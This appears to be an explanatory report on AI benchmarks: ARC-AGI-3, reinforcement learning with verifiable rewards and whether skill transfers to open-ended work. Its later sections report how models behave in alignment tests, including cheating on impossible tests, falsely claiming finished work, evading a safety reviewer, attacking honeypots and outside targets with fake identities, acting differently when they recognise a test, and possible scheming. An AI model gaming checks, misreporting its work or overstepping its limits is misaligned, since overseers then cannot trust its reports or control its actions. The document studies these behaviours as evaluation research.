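ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and reach the goal. The benchmark also compares the system's number of actions with a human baseline, so blind trial and error scores poorly even when it eventually works.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also reported that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

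The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. Without it, the model has to recover part of that reasoning as it plays. The model and the games are the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference comes from the setup. The higher score is the better guide for a company that will run Astra with its reasoning preserved, but the standard setup is fairer for comparing developers because nobody has tuned it to one company's product.

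In November, GPT-6.2 Astra still scored higher with an adapted setup (100%) than with the standard one (70.3%), according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Fable therefore leads when both models use the standard setup, although Astra's best published score is higher.

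The rise from under 1% to these scores in eight months is strong evidence against the view that models can do well only when someone spells out the task. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of the ambiguity of real work, since the player has to discover the goal. But each game's designer has fixed that goal in advance, and a program checks whether the player has reached it. A manager who asks for "a better sign-up page" may not have settled on a goal yet, and a system that is excellent at finding hidden goals could still be poor at helping someone choose one.

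## Whether skill trained on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and code comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models using an automatic grader. If this training also makes models better at work that can't be graded automatically, benchmark scores are a reasonable guide to that work. If it doesn't, scores can keep rising while performance on open-ended work improves slowly, and the gap between the two kinds of task grows.

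### Training with an automatic grader

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero almost entirely in this way. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure, which repeats four steps:

1. The model receives 32 questions in mathematics, code or logic.
2. It writes 16 answers to each question.
3. A program gives one reward if the final result matches the key or the code passes the tests, and another, with equal weight, for the right layout.
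4. An update to the model makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of the push depends on how an answer compares with the other 15 to the same question. An answer with reward r has an *advantage* of A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, ignoring layout, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

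R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a school mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds of this training. But its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and answering general questions. To make the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added example conversations and a *reward model*, a model trained on comparisons of replies to score new ones. DeepSeek used this reward in only the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training against it can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

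### Verifier's law

RLVR and benchmarks both need tasks and an easy, reliable way to mark them. Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. This matters even if no test questions leak. If developers write 100,000 new bug-fixing tasks with unit tests in the style of a popular benchmark, the model still hasn't seen the benchmark's own questions, but it has had far more practice at that kind of task than at judging research proposals.

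According to Wei's verifier's law, the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. The reasoning is that a network learns most when it can make many updates, each with a clear signal.

The prediction that all such tasks will be solved is hard to refute, since anyone can say that an unsolved task is impossible or that AI needs more time. Wei also makes a firmer prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. The results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 fit the general prediction well. However, most of Epoch AI's Erdős problems are still unsolved, even though Lean can check any proof of them. A model learns nothing from easy checking if all its attempts fail, as with the 16 wrong answers above.

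Wei's evidence for the claim about ease of training is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, so this evidence includes almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

People can also build graders for tasks that lack them. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a model to critique and compare two pieces of creative writing, then uses its verdicts as rewards. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that models optimised for writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, and tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that scores from reward models and model judges remain proxies for what people want. Learned graders are fast and scalable but noisy, and how far they extend Wei's law depends on how noisy they are.

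Wei also expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. This prediction rests on both the law and the assumption that skill transfers poorly, because if practice on checkable tasks improved all other work equally, there would be no jagged edge.

### One base model, eight training runs

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption most directly. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The runs used the same optimiser and 5,000 prompts each, and differed only in the source of the prompts and the reward.

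The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with an answer key, or from a reward model, which scored the whole reply without one.

The table gives two of the test results. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems with an answer key. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended instructions, and its score is how often a model judge prefers the tested model's reply over GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length.

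| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half web with verifier, half chat with reward model | 77.6 | 43.6 |
| Half mathematics with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 |
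| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9 points that chat training added. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5 to 82.9, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Transfer from chat to mathematics was nearly complete. Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for mathematics training, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics.

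An evaluator who had only the MATH500 scores would have missed the largest difference between the models. The mathematics run beat the chat run by 0.6 points on MATH500 (three problems out of 500) but trailed it by 31.3 points on AlpacaEval.

More training on checkable tasks probably wouldn't have closed that gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The mathematics run reached 27.2 a third of the way through training and gained only 2.7 points after that, while the chat run rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same period.

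Many of the points the model gained from mathematics training may come from learning to finish an answer rather than from transferred skill. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, a quarter of the base model's replies hit the length limit, but only 3% did after mathematics training. A smaller experiment supports this reading. Yin and colleagues repeated the training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score by only 2.5 points, from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it by 14.3. The mathematics gain was therefore 17% of the chat gain, compared with 45% for the base model, although the two models also belong to different families.

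The size of the difference on open-ended tasks depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, a Qwen model, the chat run's lead over the mathematics run fell from 31.3 points to 13.0. Both judges are language models and may score the same kinds of answers highly as the reward model does, so some of the chat run's lead could come from a style that such models reward. But the lead barely changed when Yin and colleagues controlled for length and formatting on Arena-Hard.

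All the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and wrote single replies without extended reasoning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that work for days, or about hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's preferences are a poor guide to quality.

### When training on mathematics makes a model worse

Yin and colleagues found gains almost everywhere, but other experiments found losses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table gives the results for five of those benchmarks.

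| Test | Qwen3-14B, before → after | Gemma-3-12B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Refusal accuracy (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

The same training made one model better at using tools and the other worse. Both became less accurate on the refusal test, so a model's mathematics score can rise while its safety behaviour gets worse.

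Cheng and colleagues explain the mix of gains and losses by how training changes a model's choice of strategy. Suppose that, before training, a model responds to a certain kind of request by calculating directly 30% of the time, working through cases 10%, and asking what the user wants 60%. Training on competition problems rewards the first two strategies equally and never rewards asking. In the idealised limit of their theory, asking disappears and the other two strategies keep their 3:1 ratio, rising to 75% and 25%. If choosing the right strategy always leads to success, the success rate rises from 30% to 75% on requests that need direct calculation and falls from 60% to zero on requests that need a question.

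Real training is less extreme. In 16 answers to the same question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 after. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's sample, so training did more than reduce the number of strategies.

Two earlier papers help explain when transfer works. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning were much better at keeping or improving their other abilities than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often lost them. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training in other fields improved performance in mathematics, code and science but did little for logic puzzles, simulation and tables. Its explanation is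 that models already know mathematics, code and science well from earlier training, and reinforcement learning draws out that knowledge. By the same reasoning, RLVR would help with open-ended work mostly where a model already has the ability but seldom uses it.

Most of the tests in these three papers have answer keys or programs that mark them. The results are good evidence that skill transfers unevenly between fields, but weaker evidence about whether it transfers to open-ended tasks.

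### Why benchmark scores rise together

Released models' scores seem to be evidence that skill does carry over, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and attributes 75% of the variation in scores to a single underlying factor.

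In a similar analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compares 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. One of them, GDPval, is the set of open-ended office tasks, and its ratings come from head-to-head comparisons of outputs. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the other 11 benchmarks predicted 88% of the variation in GDPval ratings. Checkable tests therefore provide a lot of information about how released models compare on at least this kind of open-ended work.

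But two measures can be correlated just because both rise over time, as height and vocabulary do in children. AI models improve at most things from year to year, and Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the data can't show how much of the agreement comes from timing.

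Yin and colleagues' results include a small example of the same effect. Across their eight trained models, the correlation between MATH500 and AlpacaEval is only about 0.08, but adding the base model, which is poor at both, raises it to 0.75. The eight trained models' MATH500 scores lie within 3.4 points of each other, so chance could be hiding a modest relationship among them.

Companies often combine RLVR with training on human preferences, as Yin and colleagues note, so checkable and open-ended scores may also rise together because developers work on both. In that case, the correlation would weaken if developers moved most of their effort to checkable tasks.

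Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out a task gap, since a gap of the same size for every model leaves the ranking unchanged.

Abilities may have become less correlated with one another. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main factor's share of the variation fell from 92% in 2023–24 to 64% once reasoning models arrived. The later figure is based on only four models, and all four benchmarks are checkable, so it can't show that open-ended ability has fallen behind. In Zhu's larger and later sample, which used different benchmarks, the share was 79%.

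### Do tests of the same trait agree?

Psychologists check what a test measures by comparing it with other tests. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it agrees less with tests of different traits. For example, two arithmetic tests should rank pupils in nearly the same order, and an arithmetic test should agree less closely with a spelling test.

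In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the trait each is supposed to measure, and compared the model rankings on the 48 that gave usable results.

Capability benchmarks for the same trait ranked models similarly, but they did not distinguish one trait from another. Rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. Among safety benchmarks, correlations between tests of the same trait were often near zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. Desai and colleagues point out that this need not mean the tests are bad, since a trait such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

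Scores on some tests correlated more strongly with tests of a different trait. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman going to the gym and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

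The result most relevant to selection bias is Desai and colleagues' finding that a shared scoring format counted about twice as much as a shared trait in predicting how strongly two benchmarks would correlate. When they classified scoring formats only by whether they used a model judge, a shared trait no longer predicted the correlation at all. Free-response tests scored by a model judge formed a separate group.

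This could mean that open-ended answers require abilities that answer-key tests miss, or that model judges share preferences that have little to do with quality. The correlations fit both explanations equally well. The study also left out tests that need human graders or more than one exchange, so it excluded most long open-ended work.

### Telling whether the gap is growing

To measure the trend, an evaluator could give several generations of models a set of checkable tasks and a set of open-ended tasks that take people equally long. The same experts would grade both sets without knowing which model produced each answer, so that a change of grader isn't mistaken for a change in ability. Suppose success on the checkable tasks rises from 60% to 80% between two generations, and success on the open-ended tasks starts at 30%. The gap, initially 30 points, would grow to 40 if open-ended success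 rose to 40%, and shrink to 20 if it rose to 60%.

The checkable tasks would have to be hard enough that no model scores close to 100%, because once a model's score can't rise any further, the gap shrinks automatically as its score on the open-ended tasks catches up. The experts would also need to give partial credit, because pass-or-fail grades can hide steady progress.

Correlations between checkable and open-ended scores would be more informative if researchers calculated them among models released within a few months of each other, which would remove most of the effect of time. If the correlation fell from one group of models to the next, that would suggest the two abilities were becoming less closely related.

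Neither measurement would show whether training was responsible. To test that, researchers could repeat Yin and colleagues' experiment on newer and larger models, measuring the open-ended gain from training on mathematics alone as a share of the gain from chat training. If that share rose, checkable training would be carrying over better. It was 45% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 43% for the 8-billion-parameter one, so doubling the size made almost no difference, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

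## Alignment tests built around a known right answer

An AI system is *aligned* to the extent that it does what its developers and users intend, including things they never thought to spell out. Although this standard is open-ended, companies report alignment in percentages, mostly in *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with new models. To get a percentage, an evaluator has to set up a situation in which one kind of behaviour is clearly wrong and leaves evidence a grader can recognise.

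### Four ways to make alignment checkable

| Kind of test | What counts as a failure | What the test cannot register |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | Picking the wrong option | What the model does when nobody lists the options |
| Refusal test | Giving real help with a harmful request | Harm that nobody asked for |
| Planted rule or temptation | Breaking the rule or taking the bait | Poor judgement in situations nobody planted |
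| Impossible task | Passing, or claiming to have finished | Skipped or sloppy work on tasks that can be done |

A multiple-choice item might describe an assistant that could finish a job faster by switching off a security log, and ask whether it should (A) switch the log off or (B) ask first. A program can grade the answer, but picking B only shows that the model can identify the answer people approve of. The same model might still switch off the log two hours into a real job, when nobody has pointed out the decision. Scores on such tests can also depend on the wrong trait, as scores on the bias test BBQ seem to depend on reasoning ability.

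A refusal test counts how often a model withholds real help from people who ask for something harmful. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports how the model handles legitimate requests that sound dangerous. The scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI built its main set from real conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Its *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into helping, came from programs tuned against earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage.

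The number of attempts matters too. If a model withstands 99% of attacks and the attacks are independent, someone with 100 tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. For its longer attacks, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

None of this covers an agent that does harm while carrying out a harmless request. Tests with planted rules come closer. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model acting as a safety reviewer blocks a command. The agent may stop or look for a safer way, but it fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a flaw in the reviewer's setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed 5% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never failed. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an access-denied error, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both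 tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them.

A *honeypot* is an opportunity to misbehave that evaluators plant in a test. OpenAI used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. It hid a second flag in nearby infrastructure that was easier to break into but outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, or 48% according to OpenAI's launch announcement. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI cautions that two planted services provide limited evidence about other tasks.

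### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

An evaluator can make a coding task impossible by changing a unit test so that it contradicts the written instructions. If the instructions require a function to round 2.5 up to 3 but the test accepts only 2, no honest solution can pass. A model that passes must have ignored the instructions, edited the test or written code that recognises the test's input. Since the true success rate is zero, the pass rate equals the gap between measured and true success, which is what the evaluator wants to measure.

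Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from system cards published in the spring of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. These rates aren't comparable, because a model can cheat and admit it, or fail without cheating and then lie about the result.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates with and without an instruction not to cheat:

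| Model and task | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible tasks on a screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible tasks on a screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction helped in three of the four cases, but on the screen tasks Opus 4.6 cheated more often after Anthropic told it not to.

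False reports have become less common on the companies' own tests. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Sol also failed to mention a broken search tool ten times as often. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of Anthropic's system card by the digital agency Digital Applied.

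Few real tasks are impossible, and on a solvable task an honest pass and a cheat get the same grade, so someone has to check how the model got its answer. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, did this for the security company Dreadnode, running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and auditing all 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't warn against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, and excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Some models found published solutions online, and others read the flag from the evaluation's own files.

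Earlier audits found little cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. In Dreadnode's experiment, stricter instructions cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and a warning increased cheating in four models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so a grader that looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

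### When nobody has stated the rule

Astra had a perfect honeypot score but did worse in a less clear-cut situation. The AI Security Institute gave it difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it wrote malicious code as a contribution to an open-source project, or created fake identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

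Only the clarity of the rule changed, so an evaluator who stated the rule to make the test easier to mark would have seen the 0.4% rate and missed the 12% rate, 30 times as high. In a subset of runs likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra's reasoning always considered what was in scope, and Astra often went ahead anyway. The tests were simulated, and Astra often suspected this, so its rate on a real network may not be 12%.

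OpenAI's workplace tests show a similar effect in Sol. They place an agent in email, sales and project-management software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs. A written policy on when to ask for confirmation cut this to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%, which suggests it had already learned most of what the policy says.

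Sometimes the ambiguity is in the developer's own rules. A *model specification* lists the principles a model should follow, and they can conflict. If a first-time novelist close to giving up asks for a frank opinion of a weak manuscript, honesty and kindness suggest different replies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. With no answer key, the researchers measured how much the models disagreed. The models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and this disagreement strongly predicted problems in the specifications, such as contradictions and ambiguous passages.

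Checking where models disagree is an easy way to find unclear rules, but their agreement doesn't show that a reply is right, because twelve models trained on similar text and similar human feedback could all make the same mistake.

Automated audits are designed to find misbehaviour that nobody planted. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays the user and simulates the software tools. It starts from a short description of a situation and adapts to what the tested model does. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception. In Anthropic's first trials, some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless in the scenario, such as putting sugar in candy. A test that scored reporting fraud as correct would have counted the same tendency as good behaviour. Such audits can fail if the simulation is unrealistic or the scoring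 model is unreliable.

OpenAI replays real situations instead of inventing them. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, had Astra and Sol each redo the final turn with simulated tools, and used a model to flag misconduct. Serious violations, such as deleting cloud data without asking, were rare, with 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Low-severity flags, typically for overstating confidence or claiming too much success, were more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

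### Overselling work that is hard to check

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes those lesser offences in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research. He writes that models skip the hard parts of a job, report that they have finished and play down whatever went wrong. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check.

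In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on several things at once and be interrupted. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the leftover code as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

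In a similar case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, saw error messages and reported that the job was done. Another wrote questions meant to take several steps to answer, but the questions included the answer to a middle step. It displayed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it at once when Greenblatt asked if there were any issues. The models seldom lied outright when questioned, so a test that used direct questions would have recorded honest answers in these cases.

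Greenblatt tried to fix the problem with a checklist, and then with a program that let the model stop only after it said the checklist was complete. Sometimes the model said this when it wasn't true. Having a second model review the work helped more, but confident write-ups could mislead the reviewers, and they often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. Their ratings could also be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. He estimates that the fixes he tailored himself to particular problems resolved about 80% of one and 50% of another.

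This evidence comes from one expert's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from what other users told him. He did not count cases systematically. His agents often ran for long periods without supervision on tasks near the limit of their ability, which he says makes the behaviour more common and more visible. He acknowledges that in many of the examples it is unclear whether the model was misaligned or just not capable enough.

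He proposes that training caused the behaviour. If developers reward a model for work that graders can't check properly, the model learns to make its work look good to the grader. Leaving out a difficult part without mentioning it may have scored better than attempting it and visibly failing. This would explain why the behaviour was most common where checking is hardest, but he had not seen the training data, so it is a guess. Some of the evidence fits a simpler explanation. Opus 4.5 tended to stop just before it ran out of *context*, the amount of text a model can work with at once, and it may have learned that running out was risky.

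Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. His forecast applies to tasks that are as difficult for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are extremely hard to check, where experts often disagree.

An employee of an AI lab replied that the essay had persuaded them the behaviour was more common than they had thought, but that it left out some good news. Several more frightening kinds of misalignment, such as seeking power across many situations or deliberately subverting safety tests, had once seemed plausible at this level of ability but had not appeared. The employee thought current models follow bad habits and don't plan to deceive. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. Both think poor work on hard-to-check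 tasks is a serious problem, and they disagree mostly about how reassuring the absence of the other problems should be.

The lower rates of false reporting in Astra and Fable 5 fit the forecast that the easily noticed forms would improve. But a fixed set of tasks can exaggerate such progress. Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in a test and cheats on half of the rest, so its measured cheating rate is 20%. If its successor can do 90% and still cheats on half of the rest, the rate falls to 5%, even though the model is just as likely to cheat on a task it can't do. Impossible tasks avoid this error because a more capable model still can't do them.

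Some evidence also suggests that subtler forms of misbehavior have persisted. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November test of Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished cheating benchmark from Goodhart Labs. The model cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Peralice at first took some of the flagged runs for grader errors because the model's explanations sounded honest, but then found that the numbers it described differed from those in its code. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5 and has improved mainly at avoiding one kind of obvious trap.

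### Can undetected errors add up?

If models oversell their work in software, they may do the same when they research the safety of their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead a developer to release a dangerous system in the sincere belief that it was safe. Their argument doesn't require any model to be *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. It runs as follows:

1. Before deploying a new model, developers need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the chance that the model is scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
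2. Nobody can safely measure this directly, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They have to judge how much each result reveals and how to combine the results.
3. Human judgement on these questions is systematically flawed, so the assessment will contain errors that reviewers don't notice.
4. When AI agents do the research, the errors will be harder to notice than in human research.
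5. Trial and error will not correct them in time, because developers may learn that an assessment was too optimistic only after they have deployed the model.

Combining results can be misleading because they often share assumptions. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten research papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. That is about 50 times the estimate that assumes independence, even if every paper was done carefully.

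Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI research would be worse in this respect. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones judges miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than people have time to read. Eventually, their arguments may be too alien for anyone to follow.

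The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones is the least tested part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and Greenblatt's models usually reported their errors when he asked. Developers can also rerun an AI's experiment far more cheaply than a human team's. But the same model will miss the same errors in a rerun, and Greenblatt's experience with reviewers suggests that a persuasive write-up can mislead another copy of the model.

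A more serious objection is that developers can learn by trial and error. They release models in small steps, so a flawed assessment of one model might lead to an embarrassing incident long before it leads to a disaster. This has already happened at least once. Hard ExploitGym problems were central to a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI responded with stricter controls, the honeypot test and wider monitoring. This kind of correction depends on models failing visibly while the stakes are low. A scheming model would try to behave well until the stakes were high, so early incidents might expose carelessness but not scheming. The strength of the objection depends largely on how often dangerous models would visibly misbehave early.

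Optimists also expect models to learn good judgement from training on a wider range of checkable tasks. Models already write well, even though writing seems to be a skill without clear right answers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise because people can recognise good writing and reward it. For judgements that people get wrong, they propose either predicting how training on easier tasks will generalise or breaking the judgement into parts that people can check. Neither method is ready, and anyone who trains a model on easier tasks still needs a way to check whether it has learned the harder one.

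Checkable alignment tests do little to settle the dispute. The AI Security Institute looked for cases of Astra sabotaging safety research without being asked to and found none. That is evidence against scheming, but the argument already assumes that the agents aren't scheming. An agent whose research was sincere but mistaken would pass the same test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a better test, in which agents continue a real research project from its notes and code. The project would have ended after the agents' training cutoff, and the evaluators would know how it turned out, so they could check the agents' judgement against the outcome.

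### Models that recognise a test

An alignment test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra's reasoning contained references to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and its three days of testing.

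Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what a model does. peralice tested this by adding one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, fell from 57% to 53%. If a model recognises half of its tests, and cheats 7% of the time when it recognises one and 34% of the time otherwise, its measured rate will be about 20% but its rate in real use will be 34%. The experiment covered only one environment, and most tests contain much weaker hints than an explicit announcement.

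Anthropic's own automated audits also suggest that awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. Investigators examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model decided that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

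A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. Fable 5.2 behaved better when it expected a grade. A model that believes it is in a simulation may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone, which might explain some of Astra's attacks on simulated open-source projects. The AI Security Institute warns against relying on that explanation, because in earlier real incidents other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then exceeded their limits.

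Whether a test is recognisable is a separate problem from whether its result is checkable. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from open-ended audits with no answer key, so removing the key doesn't hide the test. An evaluator could also hide a checkable test in ordinary work by replaying a real task in which an employee had forbidden a certain command, then searching the log for that command.

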